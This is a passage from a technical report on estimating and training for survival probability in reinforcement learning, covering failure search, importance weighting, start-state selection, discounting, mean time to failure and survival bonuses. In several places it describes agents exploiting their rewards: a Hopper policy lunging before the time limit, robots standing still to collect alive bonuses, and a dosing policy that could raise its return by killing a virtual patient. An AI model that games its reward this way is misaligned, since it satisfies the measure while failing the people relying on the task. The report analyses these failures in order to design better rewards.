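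The typical humanoid policy trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran another 300,000 random episodes would still have more than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no falls.

Uesato and colleagues made the search more efficient by using failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker. They trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the start state, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. The final policy fails too rarely to provide much training data, but if the same tracks or poses are difficult for both weak and strong policies, the early failures help identify which start states to test. The search still works if the network overestimates every failure probability tenfold, because the start states stay in the right order.

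To find a failure, the tester draws many start states, runs the policy from the one a predictor rates as riskiest, and repeats this with new draws. On the driving task, this took a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. On the humanoid task, it took 33 instead of 110,000. Across five policies, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

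Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, since the tester deliberately chose difficult starts. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each failure by

(how often the start state occurs normally) / (how often the tester chose it).

Suppose 1 per cent of start poses are difficult and lead to a fall 10 per cent of the time, while the rest are safe. The true failure rate is then 0.001, so a tester would expect one fall in 1,000 ordinary episodes. A tester who instead runs 500 episodes from difficult poses and 500 from safe ones will see about 50 falls. Difficult poses make up 1 per cent of normal starts but 50 per cent of this test, so each fall counts as 0.02 of a fall. With 50 falls, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, which matches the true rate.

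The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start state that can lead to a failure has a chance of being selected. But a poor predictor makes the estimate vary more between tests. If the easy poses could also lead to a fall, each fall there would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single one would roughly triple the estimate. Most tests would include no such falls and give an estimate that is too low, while a few would give one that is much too high.

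Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when the tester weights each start state's usual chance of selection by the square root of its failure probability. A start state with a 25 per cent risk of failure then gets five times the weight of one with a 1 per cent risk. In practice, the tester draws a start state from the usual distribution, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise draws again.

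| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

These are the numbers of episodes needed to get within a factor of 3 of the true rate in 95 per cent of tests. The savings are much smaller than for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the policy fails. The 95 per cent is a success rate that Uesato and colleagues observed by comparing estimates with reference values from millions of episodes, not a proven guarantee like the Okamoto bound. A tester working on a new task would have no such reference values.

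The predictor also helped choose between 50 humanoid checkpoints. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester chose a policy over three times as reliable as the one random testing would select on average. The method depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to earlier versions. If training removes all the old weaknesses and creates a new one, the predictor may steer the test away from the new one. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

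Importance splitting is an older approach that doesn't need weaker policies. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common stages. For a robot near a wall, these might be coming within 50 cm, coming within 10 cm and hitting it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes come within 50 cm. The tester saves the state at that moment in each and starts another 1,000 runs from the saved states, each lasting only the time steps left in the original episode. If 100 of those come within 10 cm, and 100 of 1,000 runs from there end in a crash, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This estimate is based on 100 crashes, whereas 3,000 ordinary episodes would produce about three.

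Splitting requires a simulator that can restore saved states, such as Scherer's modified version of Safety-Gymnasium, and a measure of how close the robot is to failing. On Circle, the distance to the wall would be an obvious measure. Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation, a method of this type, because they recorded only whether the policy failed. The Okamoto formula doesn't apply to splitting because many runs share the same saved states and so aren't independent.

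A search that finds no failures may mean that the policy is safe or that the search was poor. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this problem when the tester has a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states. The method first calculates the highest and lowest probability of staying safe from each state under any policy. It then checks which action the tested policy takes in the states where the choice makes the most difference, fixes those actions in the model and recalculates both limits.

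The lower limit assumes the worst possible action in every state the program hasn't checked. If it reaches 0.97 for some state, the policy's survival probability from there is at least 0.97 under the model, with no statistical error. Racetrack has few enough states for this method. The robots in Safety-Gymnasium have continuous positions and speeds, so a tester would first have to build a simplified finite model, and the guarantee would apply only to that model. For very large models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and check only some states in each group. This saves time but can miss unsafe actions in the unchecked states.

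## Choosing training states by survival probability

RARE tests a policy during training to decide where the next episodes should start. In Safety Gymnasium, Scherer measured return in these tests and survival only in the final tests. Scherer suggests that survival probability could replace return "with small changes" but did not try it. In the experiments, RARE's balancing factor ψ was an average of returns, although the thesis's appendix labels the limits on ψ as survival probability thresholds.

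The code change may well be small, but it is harder to make sure that the resulting numbers identify the right states. The invented examples and the calculations below are this report's own, though many use Scherer's settings.

### No bounds to guess

RARE needs evaluation values between 0 and 1. Survival already lies in that range, but return has to be rescaled:

value = (return − low) / (high − low).

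The experimenter has to guess the two bounds before training. For Circle, Scherer used −2.5 and 30. RAREID with PPO earned a return of 20.45 with Car at level 0, which these bounds normalize to 0.71. RARE uses 1 as the best value wherever there is no earlier measurement, so a new place with this return would show a regret of 0.29. Part of that regret may be due only to an upper bound that was set too high.

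On Goal, the guessed upper bound was far too low. It was 25, or five goals at a reward of 5 each, but SAC with RAREID went on to average 55.97 with Car at level 1, which scales to 2.13. If the program cuts values off at 1, a state that leads to five goals looks as good as one that leads to eleven. If it doesn't, new places get a negative regret, although RARE is supposed to favour them.

A program could also learn the bounds as it runs. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. RARE could similarly track the lowest and highest returns it has measured, but each new extreme would change the scale, so it would also have to rescale the old values.

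Survival probability avoids these problems, but it can't guide training where there is nothing to crash into. On Circle at level 0, every state would have a survival probability of 1 and a regret of 0, no matter how slowly the robot drove.

### Restoring the whole situation

A survival estimate for a saved state is meaningful only if the simulator can return to that state exactly. Suppose a robot is 10 cm from a wall and heading for it. If the simulator restores the robot's position but not its speed, the robot starts at rest, and the estimate makes a dangerous state look safe.

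Scherer's version saves the joint positions and velocities, the motor activations, the time, the last control inputs and the layout of the obstacles. On Goal, it also has to stop the benchmark from moving the target after a reset. For simulators without a restore function, RARE falls back on a second policy that drives to the saved state. This policy would probably arrive at a slightly different speed or angle, which matters most close to an obstacle.

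Test episodes that start from the same exactly restored state need some randomness to differ. On Circle, unless the simulator adds noise, the only randomness is in the policy's choice of actions. A policy that always took its preferred action would then repeat the same episode every time, and its survival probability from any saved state would be exactly 0 or 1. Scherer let the policies sample their actions during the evaluation stages so the episodes could differ.

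On Goal, the program also resets the random seed to its saved value. If that seed controls where later targets appear, all test episodes from one state may get nearly the same series of targets. The estimate would then apply to that series rather than to the task in general.

### The same number of steps ahead

Survival always refers to a number of steps. Pranger and colleagues make this explicit by defining the probability of satisfying a safety property for a state s and a number of steps n, both for a given policy and for the best possible one. With survival as the property, the regret is

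R(s, n) = S_best(s, n) − S(s, n),

and both terms need the same n.

Suppose a policy on Circle has a 0.60 probability of surviving 500 steps, with the same risk at every step. Its probability of surviving 50 steps is then 0.95. If an episode restarts from a state saved at step 450 and keeps the old step count, the robot has only 50 steps left to survive, so the state appears much safer even though the policy drives no better. Return would make the same state appear worse, because the robot can collect little reward in 50 steps. Scherer's program stores the step count with each state, but the thesis doesn't specify whether a restored episode continues from it.

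The simplest solution is to start every test episode at step 0, but the horizon need not be the full 500 steps. Suppose the robot gets clear of a wall 95 per cent of the time from one state and 75 per cent from another, then survives the remaining laps with probability 0.60 in both cases. The survival probabilities are 0.57 and 0.45 over the full episode, but 0.95 and 0.75 over a horizon just long enough to get clear, so the difference is easier to detect over the short horizon. A short horizon also takes less computation, but it misses mistakes that lead to a crash much later.

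### Which states count as neighbours

RARE uses the best survival probability measured nearby as its estimate of the highest achievable from a state. On Goal, Scherer's archive treats states in the same x-y cell as neighbours even when the obstacles have moved. Suppose the robot once had a survival probability of 0.95 in some cell. In a later layout, it arrives in the same cell at full speed with a hazard just ahead, and no policy could achieve more than 0.30. If the current policy achieves 0.30, its true regret is 0, but RARE calculates 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 and keeps sending the robot back there.

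The walls on Circle don't move, so the comparison is fairer. But position still leaves out speed and heading, and a robot driving along a wall is much safer than one driving towards it from the same spot.

Scherer proposes replacing the cells with a learned summary of each state, and Gros and colleagues have similar plans. A simpler option for Goal would be to group states by the robot's speed and its distance-sensor readings, which show how far away the hazards are in each direction. Two states would then be neighbours if the robot faced a similar danger, wherever it was on the map.

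### Ten episodes are too few

Scherer's evaluation stages ran at least ten episodes per state. With ten episodes each, a state with a true survival probability of 0.7 will score higher than one with 0.9 about 7 per cent of the time and tie with it another 12 per cent. These errors might be tolerable, because an occasional wrong choice of start state does little harm.

The larger problem is that RARE keeps the best estimate, and the best of many imprecise estimates is usually too high. For example, the current policy may already be perfect in a state from which it survives only 60 per cent of the time. After 20 evaluation stages of ten episodes each, the best estimate will average about 0.87, so RARE will typically calculate a regret of 0.27 even though the policy cannot improve there. With 185 episodes per stage, enough for a tolerance of 0.1, the best estimate would be about 0.67 and the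 false regret only 0.07.

Return has the same bias, but it may need fewer episodes if the returns from a state are all similar. Survival has only two possible outcomes per episode, and it treats a crash at step 20 the same as one at step 400. Mean episode length divided by the horizon also lies between 0 and 1, but it would take into account when a crash happens.

### When a crash is unavoidable

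In some saved states, the robot cannot avoid crashing because it is too close to the wall and moving too fast to turn. RARE probably collects many of these states because it prioritizes states where the value estimate changes sharply between steps, which is likely just before an unexpected crash.

The next table compares three saved states on Circle. The shares use RARE's weights with Scherer's constant of 0.01, but the regrets are not rescaled.

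| State | Survival now | Best possible | Share of starts without regret | Share with true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast to avoid the wall | 0 | 0 | 58% | 2% |
| Fast, but can still turn | 0.40 | 0.90 | 35% | 88% |
| In the middle of a lap | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6% | 10% |

Without the regret term, the hopeless state gets the most starts, but its episodes are short. If they last 5 steps and the others average 300, they take up only about 2 per cent of the training steps. Little training would therefore be wasted in Scherer's runs, which had a fixed number of steps. The Racetrack runs had a fixed number of episodes, so the same share of starts would use up over half of them.

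The regret term solves the problem only if RARE has the true maximum value for each state. When RARE first tests the hopeless state, it may have no earlier measurement nearby and use a maximum of 1. Later, the highest value recorded in the same cell may be 0.95, from a robot that passed through safely. In both cases, the hopeless state appears to have the most room for improvement. A model checker could compute the true maximum on Racetrack, but not directly for the robots in Safety Gymnasium.

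### What the tests cost

Scherer's archive held 25 states, or 26 including the start at the centre. The table shows the number of simulated steps if every test episode runs to the task's step limit. Crashes would lower these figures.

| | Circle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 500 | 1,000 |
| One stage, 10 episodes per state | 130,000 | 260,000 |
| One stage, 185 episodes per state | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |
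| Stages per training run | 20 | 100 |
| All stages, 10 episodes per state | 2.6 million | 26 million |
| All stages, 185 episodes per state | 48 million | 481 million |
| Training steps | 1 million | 5 million |

The Circle column shows the shorter runs, without a crash penalty. A single stage on Goal with 185 episodes per state could take almost five times as many steps as one of these runs takes in total.

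By comparison, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of neural policies in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. Each test ran 512 copies of the environment for 600 steps, for a total of about 307,000 steps, and usually produced over 2,000 episodes. A RARE stage on Goal with only ten episodes per state can take nearly as many steps, and a training run has 100 such stages.

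Testing would also take more episodes than the training it guides. Scherer's program trained for 50,000 steps between stages, or 100 full-length episodes on Circle. It would run 260 test episodes to choose where those 100 should start, or 4,810 with the more precise estimates. Test steps take less computation than training steps because the network doesn't learn from them, and they can run in parallel, but with so many more of them, testing would still take most of the computing time.

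With 185 episodes per state, shortening the test horizon to 100 steps would reduce a stage to 481,000 steps on either task. Testing less often would save more, but the estimates would describe an older policy.

### Does it encourage passive policies?

RARE uses survival to guide training but leaves the reward unchanged, so it doesn't directly reward inaction. A policy that stands still has perfect survival but receives no reward.

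But when RARE uses survival as the evaluation function, it also cannot detect that a policy has stopped doing the task. Suppose a policy on Circle used to earn a return of 20 per episode and has since learned to stand still. With return as the evaluation function, its value falls from 0.69 to 0.08, so the regret rises to about 0.62. With survival, its value rises to 1 and the regret falls to zero.

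The balancing factor ψ makes this worse. RARE starts more episodes from the archive when the policy does well from the original start, and a parked robot scores perfectly on survival, so ψ rises to its upper limit of 0.8. If all 26 states have the same regret, only 1 per cent of episodes begin at the original start, compared with 14 per cent if RARE uses return and ψ falls to its lower limit of 0.2. The archive may contain a state close to a target, which could help the robot discover that driving leads to reward, but using survival does not make RARE more likely to choose that state.

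Practice in dangerous places can also teach caution too early. On the Goal task, with a reward of 5 and a crash penalty of 2.5, driving yields a net gain only above 0.5 goals per crash. A new policy might reach 0.8 from ordinary starts but only 0.3 from starts beside a hazard. If most episodes start beside hazards, the policy may learn to keep still, and it could then do the same in safer places.

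An evaluation function that also measures part of the task would be better. On Circle, it could be the probability of surviving and completing a lap, and on Goal, the probability of surviving and reaching at least one target. Both lie between 0 and 1, and a parked robot would score 0. The horizon would have to be long enough for the robot to complete a lap or reach a target, which conflicts with using short tests to save computation.

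### Restarting where the agent broke a rule

*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Donti and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method that doesn't use survival estimates. It starts some training episodes near states where the agent broke a safety rule. When a violation occurs, the program takes the state one step earlier and draws a small interval around each of its features, such as each distance reading. These intervals form a retrain area, and the program merges similar areas. The next episode starts in a randomly chosen retrain area with probability ε and from an ordinary start otherwise. This ε is unrelated to the tolerance, and it shrinks as training goes on.

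The method needs no test episodes, so it avoids the overhead shown in the table, but it can't distinguish hopeless areas from promising ones or detect when the agent has mastered an area. One step before a violation may also be too late for a robot with a lot of momentum to avoid it. Like RARE, the method needs a simulator that can start from chosen states, and it assumes that states close to a violation are dangerous too.

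Marzari and colleagues ran each method 50 times on four tasks. Some runs used versions of PPO and the related algorithm TRPO that adjust a penalty during training to keep the cost below a limit. The table shows the fraction of training steps during which the agents in these runs violated the limit.

| Task | PPO | PPO with retraining | TRPO | TRPO with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
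| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid, no overloads | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation, no collisions | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Retraining greatly helped the agents keep to the speed limits, but mainly during training. By the end, the versions without retraining also kept to the limits on these two tasks, and they earned more reward. In navigation, the final costs were similar, and the agents with retraining navigated better.

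On the power grid, retraining increased the violations. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to restarting the agent while the grid was unstable, though they report that it learned to manage the grid better in the long run. Because small changes can have large effects in a power grid, they used exact saved states for this task instead of intervals around them. Unsuitable neighbouring states therefore can't explain the extra violations. Some of the saved states may have been impossible to recover from. A regret estimate might have revealed this, but the experiment didn't test it.

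The researchers also used a verification program to calculate what percentage of each of three retrain areas would lead each navigation policy to collide. Retraining lowered this percentage in 10 of 12 comparisons. With ordinary PPO, for example, it fell from 0.59 to 0.22 per cent in the third area. The areas came from the retraining runs, so this test favoured the agents that had practised there.

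These results support restarting near violations in some tasks, but they don't show that survival is a good way to choose among the saved states. A direct comparison on Circle could train policies from the same kind of archive, with states chosen at random, by return regret or by survival regret. Each version would need the same total number of simulated steps, including those used to test states, because the two regret versions could otherwise perform better just by using far more computation.

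## Balancing and walking, where survival is the reward

Using survival probability to choose start states leaves the reward unchanged. In a balancing task, survival can be the reward itself, because the whole task is to stay upright. The standard example is cart-pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In Gymnasium's version, the policy earns 1 point for every step, including the one on which it fails, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page. An episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

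Without discounting, the return equals the episode length, which is close to a measure of survival but not the same. Gymnasium sets a return of 475 as the threshold for a good policy. A policy that drops the pole at step 475 in every episode meets this threshold, but its survival probability is 0. Another policy, which drops the pole almost at once in 5 per cent of episodes and never in the rest, also averages about 475 but has a survival probability of 0.95. These two policies are invented, as are the other examples below without a named source.

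### Discounting as a random horizon

Most algorithms train on the discounted return, which moves further away from survival to a fixed step. If T is again the step at which the policy fails, the policy earns the point for step t + 1 only if T > t, and discounting multiplies that point by γ^t. Without a step limit, the mean return is

P(T > 0) + γP(T > 1) + γ²P(T > 2) + …

Now suppose a tester draws a new horizon N at random for every episode, with P(N = t) = (1 − γ)γ^t. This is a geometric distribution. It describes how often a biased coin lands heads before the first tails, if heads has probability γ. The policy outlives the random horizon with probability

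P(T > N) = (1 − γ) × (P(T > 0) + γP(T > 1) + γ²P(T > 2) + …),

so the mean discounted return is P(T > N) / (1 − γ). Training on it does maximise a survival probability, but for a random horizon that is usually short. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the same link in terms of hazard: γ is the probability that the episode continues for another step, as if the environment had a constant hazard rate. With γ = 0.99, that hazard is 1 per cent per step, even if the pole never falls.

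The random horizon then averages 99 steps and is shorter than 69 steps half the time. Step 500 has a weight of 0.007, so a fall near the end of the episode hardly affects the return. The table compares three policies over 500 steps.

| Policy | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Mean length | Survival to step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 20 in 10% of episodes, otherwise never | 91.2 | 452 | 0.90 |
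| Always falls at step 300 | 95.1 | 300 | 0 |
| Always falls at step 490 | 99.3 | 490 | 0 |

The only policy that ever survives has the lowest discounted return. Raising γ to 0.998 makes the random horizon average about 500 steps, which moves this policy ahead of the one that falls at step 300. The policy that always falls at step 490 still ranks first, as it does without discounting.

### A reward for lasting to a fixed step

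The reward also has to change for the return to match survival to a fixed step. If the policy receives 1 for completing step H without a failure and 0 for everything else, the mean return without discounting is exactly S(H). A reward of −1 for failing and 0 otherwise gives S(H) − 1, which ranks policies in the same order. Cart-pole has the −1 version as an option, but it works only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 20 lowers the return by 0.83 and a fall at step 300 by only 0.05, so the policy that always falls at step 300 would again have a higher mean return than the one that usually survives.

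The policy also needs the number of remaining steps as an input. A cart drifting slowly towards the edge of the track is safe with 5 steps left but in trouble with 300 left. A network that receives only the position and speed has to give both situations the same value and choose the same action. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) added the remaining time to the network's input on 19 simulated control tasks, which considerably improved PPO's performance and stability. The improvement was largest without discounting, where ordinary PPO often failed badly.

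A policy with access to the deadline may also exploit it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Pardo and colleagues' policy learned to throw the robot forward just before the time limit to gain some extra distance. The robot would have fallen if the episode had continued. A reward for surviving exactly H steps likewise provides no incentive for good balance at step H.

### Turning a product into a sum

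If each step scores 1 when the system is safe and 0 when it isn't, the product of the scores is 1 for a safe run and 0 for any run with a failure. The average of this product over runs is the probability of surviving to a fixed step. Reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards, not products, so it isn't obvious that they can maximise this probability.

The survival probability is a product of per-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over steps. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024) explain in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* that the terms of this sum can't serve as rewards based on the current state. Each term is the log-probability of being safe at that step given safety at all earlier steps, so it depends on the earlier course of the run.

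Their solution has three parts:

- The state includes a clock that counts down the remaining time.
- A run that leaves the safe region stops there and can't earn anything later, even if the real system would have drifted back.
- The reward is 1 if the run is still going when the clock reaches its last step, and 0 at every other moment.

A safe run of four steps earns 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and a run that fails at any step earns 0. The sum therefore equals the product in every run, and the mean return is the survival probability. The value the network learns for an action estimates the chance of surviving the remaining time if the policy takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Unlike a DSMC result, this estimate has no stated tolerance, because the network may be wrong.

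The drawback is that a policy gets no feedback until the end of a run, and none at all if it always fails. Hoshino and Nakahira address this by using physics in the network's training. If the equations of motion and the amount of noise are known, the highest achievable survival probability must satisfy a differential equation. It must also be 0 at the edge of the safe region and 1 inside it when no time remains. They penalise estimates that violate these conditions, so the network can use the known values at the edges and the deadline to estimate survival from states the system has rarely or never visited.

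They tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables, where a controller had to keep one of them between −1 and 1 for 2 time units. Over eight training runs, ordinary deep Q-learning often failed to find a safe policy, while the physics-informed version found one with fewer samples. It learned about as quickly as a method that had an extra reward for staying away from the edges, without needing that reward. It also estimated survival over 2 time units accurately after training on episodes of only 1 or 1.5, and these shorter episodes reduced the number of failures during training.

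A walking robot has far more than two variables. Giving the physics penalty too much weight also made training unstable. *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (2024) applies the same conversion to a car that must control a skid. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) covers the wider class of problems in which a system must reach a target before it enters an unsafe region.

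### Every walker falls eventually

A fixed horizon suits tasks with a natural end, which walking often lacks. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, studied simple walkers on ground whose slope or height changes at random with each step. Under many kinds of noise, including normally distributed noise, an unlucky series of steps will eventually make any walker fall. The probability of survival over an unlimited horizon is therefore 0 for good and bad walkers alike, so it can't be used to compare them. Byl and Tedrake call such walkers metastable, a physics term for states that last a long time but not forever, and compare them by mean time to failure, the average number of steps before a fall.

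To calculate it, they divide the walker's possible states into a finite set and simulate one step from each. This gives a transition matrix, a table of the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A fallen walker stays fallen. The following example has two states besides fallen.

| From | To steady | To stumbling | To fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Stumbling | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

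Let a be the mean number of steps to a fall from the steady state and b the mean number from the stumbling state. Each is one step plus the mean number remaining after it:

a = 1 + 0.98a + 0.02b

b = 1 + 0.5a + 0.3b

The solution is a = 180 and b = 130. For any number of states, the vector of mean times is m = (I − Q)⁻¹1, where Q is the matrix without the fallen state, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

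A stumbling walker has almost the same expected lifetime as a steady one, because it either falls soon or recovers, and after recovery the stumble no longer affects its risk of falling. After a few steps, the hazard rate of a walker that is still upright settles at about 1 − λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q and the factor by which each further step multiplies the probability of being upright. Here λ is 0.9944, so the mean time to failure is about 1 / (1 − 0.9944), or 179 steps. The mean is longer than a typical lifetime, since half of the walkers that start steady fall within 125 steps and only 37 per cent last longer than 180.

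One of Byl and Tedrake's models was a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, which rolls downhill on its spokes as if they were legs. When the slope averaged 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5, λ was 0.999998446 and the mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps. At a constant hazard, the wheel's survival probability is 0.998 over 1,000 steps but 0.21 over a million, so a survival probability is hard to interpret without its horizon.

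The horizon also affects how well survival distinguishes two policies. Byl and Tedrake trained a two-legged walker with a motor at the hip on ground whose height changed by a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. Without information about the ground ahead, it lasted 76 steps on average. Given the height of the next step, it lasted 12,000. The survival probabilities below follow from these averages if the hazard is constant.

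| Horizon | No information ahead | Next step known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100 steps | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 steps | 0 | 0.0002 |

Both walkers look safe over 5 steps and unsafe over 100,000, but mean time to failure distinguishes them without a choice of horizon. A tester can estimate it without waiting for every walker to fall, by dividing the total number of steps by the number of falls. If 100 episodes of at most 1,000 steps contain 5 falls and 97,500 steps in total, the estimate is 97,500 / 5 = 19,500 steps. The mean episode length is only 975 steps and could never exceed 1,000. The estimate is very rough with only 5 falls, and it assumes that the hazard stays the same after step 1,000, which would be wrong for a robot whose motors overheat.

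Byl and Tedrake point out that mean time to failure is also the return of a policy that earns 1 for every step before a fall, which is cart-pole's reward apart from the point for the last step. Reinforcement-learning methods can therefore estimate it when there are too many states for a matrix. To find their best controllers, however, they used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a random horizon of 9 steps on average. With a constant hazard h, the mean discounted return is

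1 / (1 − γ + γh),

so a lower hazard always gives a higher return, and discounting doesn't change the ranking. It does hide the size of the difference. With γ = 0.9, the walkers that last 76 and 12,000 steps would have returns of 8.9 and 10.0. An improvement by a factor of 158 in time to failure raises the return by only 12 per cent, and a neural network with small errors in its estimates could easily miss the differences between good walkers.

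### When the step limit is not a failure

Even when a task has no natural end, training episodes usually stop after a fixed number of steps so that the robot can practise from a variety of starts. The learning algorithm must distinguish this time-out from a fall, after which the robot earns no more reward. At a time-out, the robot is still upright and would have earned more, so the algorithm should add its own estimate of that future reward, a step known as bootstrapping.

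A cart-pole policy that never drops the pole has a true value of 100 at every step when γ = 0.99. If the algorithm treats the 500-step limit as a failure, the last step appears to be worth only 1. The discounted return from each step to the end then averages about 80 over the episode, which is the value of a policy that falls about once every 400 steps. This error grows as the policy improves, because more of its episodes end at the limit.

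When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at time-outs, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. Older versions of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, made it easy to confuse time-outs with true terminations because they reported both with a single "done" signal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, version 0.26 replaced that signal with "terminated", for an ending that belongs to the task, and "truncated", for one imposed from outside, such as a time limit.

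Bootstrapping is wrong if the task really ends at step H. When the task is to survive to a fixed step, the value after that step is 0, and the policy has already received its reward of 1 for reaching it. The state should therefore include the clock for such tasks, but it doesn't need to for a robot that should walk indefinitely.

Current work on humanoid robots distinguishes more finely between the ways an episode can end. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid to walk, climb and vault over obstacles. They bootstrap when time runs out or the robot leaves its patch of terrain, since neither is a failure. A torso collision normally ends the episode as a failure. If the robot tips more than 63 degrees from upright, the episode has only a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, so the robot has 100 steps on average to regain its balance.

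This gives the robot the practice in recovering that Scherer's version of Circle ruled out. But it also makes the share of training episodes without a failure different from a survival probability in the usual sense. If a robot tips over for 20 steps and then recovers, there is an 82 per cent chance that the program never records a failure. Measuring how often the robot tips over requires a separate test with a fixed definition.

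### Bonuses that teach a robot to stand still

Cart-pole needs no reward beyond survival because balancing is the task. A walking robot also has to go somewhere, so designers add an "alive" bonus for each step to the rewards for movement. In work on humanoid robots, *RuN* (2025) gives 1 point for each step the robot stays up and −200 for a failure, while *HuMBLE* (2026) uses a constant bonus to encourage longer episodes and keep the total reward positive. Without such a bonus, penalties for jerky or wasteful movement can make falling score higher than walking. If an unskilled robot loses a net 0.5 points per step, it loses 250 points by walking for 500 steps but only 5 by falling at step 10. A bonus of 1 point per step turns that loss into a gain of 0.5.

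Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact effect of a constant bonus. Adding b to the reward at every step that the policy survives adds

b × P(the policy outlives the random horizon) / (1 − γ)

to the mean discounted return. The bonus therefore sets how much survival counts relative to the task, and a bonus that is too large makes a passive policy the best one.

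Suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step for walking, on top of a survival bonus, and has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. If it stands still, it earns only the bonus but never falls. With γ = 0.99, standing still gives the higher return if the bonus is above about 0.5. With γ = 0.999, the threshold drops to about 0.05, because the rewards lost after a fall are discounted less. A designer who raises γ to make the robot plan further ahead may also have to lower the bonus.

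Pardo and colleagues saw this behaviour on Hopper. Without discounting, and without the remaining time as an input, PPO learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus. With the same reward and the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop forward, so the bonus wasn't the only cause. Leaving out the remaining time had made training very unstable, and standing still at least brought in a reliable reward.

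A robot can learn to stand still even without an explicit alive bonus. On stepping stones and narrow beams, Chen and colleagues' humanoid tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. Their reward gave up to 2 points per step for matching the commanded speed, 2 for matching the commanded turning rate and 1.1 for staying upright. A robot commanded to walk straight ahead receives the last two in full if it stands still, for a total of 3.1 points per step, compared with 5.1 for walking.

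Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded one, so the robot could slow down at an obstacle without losing it. Suppose an attempt to cross ends in either an immediate fall or endless safe walking, and ignore the smaller penalties and any speed reward for standing still. Crossing is then better than standing still if the risk of a fall is below 39 per cent without the bonus, or below 53 per cent with it. A robot at the start of training may well fall more often than that. Training also starts on easier terrain, and a robot moves to a harder level only after covering enough ground at roughly the commanded speed, so it can't advance by standing still.

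Milosevic and colleagues instead build movement into the definition of survival. At each step, their method measures how far the robot exceeds its limits on speed, ground impact, joint torque and muscle use. It then treats the run as continuing with probability e^(−λc), where c is the total violation and λ sets how strict the method is. With λ = 1, a violation of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance of continuing. The simulation doesn't have to stop, because the method only gives less weight to current and future rewards. If the speed limits include a minimum, a robot that stands still has a falling probability of survival, so the bonus soon counts for little.

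Within this scheme, the reward for walking is 1 minus an effort penalty. The 1 is the survival bonus, and the penalty favours an economical gait. On a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, the method produced a gait as realistic as that of an established technique. It reached its best match after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the other technique. The method's survival probability depends on the chosen λ and includes violations that would never make a robot fall, so it does not estimate how often the humanoid stays on its feet.

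## Insulin dosing, where failure must be penalised

In insulin dosing, the reward measures how far blood glucose is from a healthy level and can be negative at almost every step. A policy can therefore improve its return by killing the virtual patient, which ends the episode and stops the penalties. Similarly, a walking robot that gets no bonus for staying up may lose fewer points by falling early than by walking badly.

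People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages their health over time, while too much can lower their glucose far enough to cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. The program has to keep glucose within a range, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), for as long as the person wears the device, so it has no final goal to reach.

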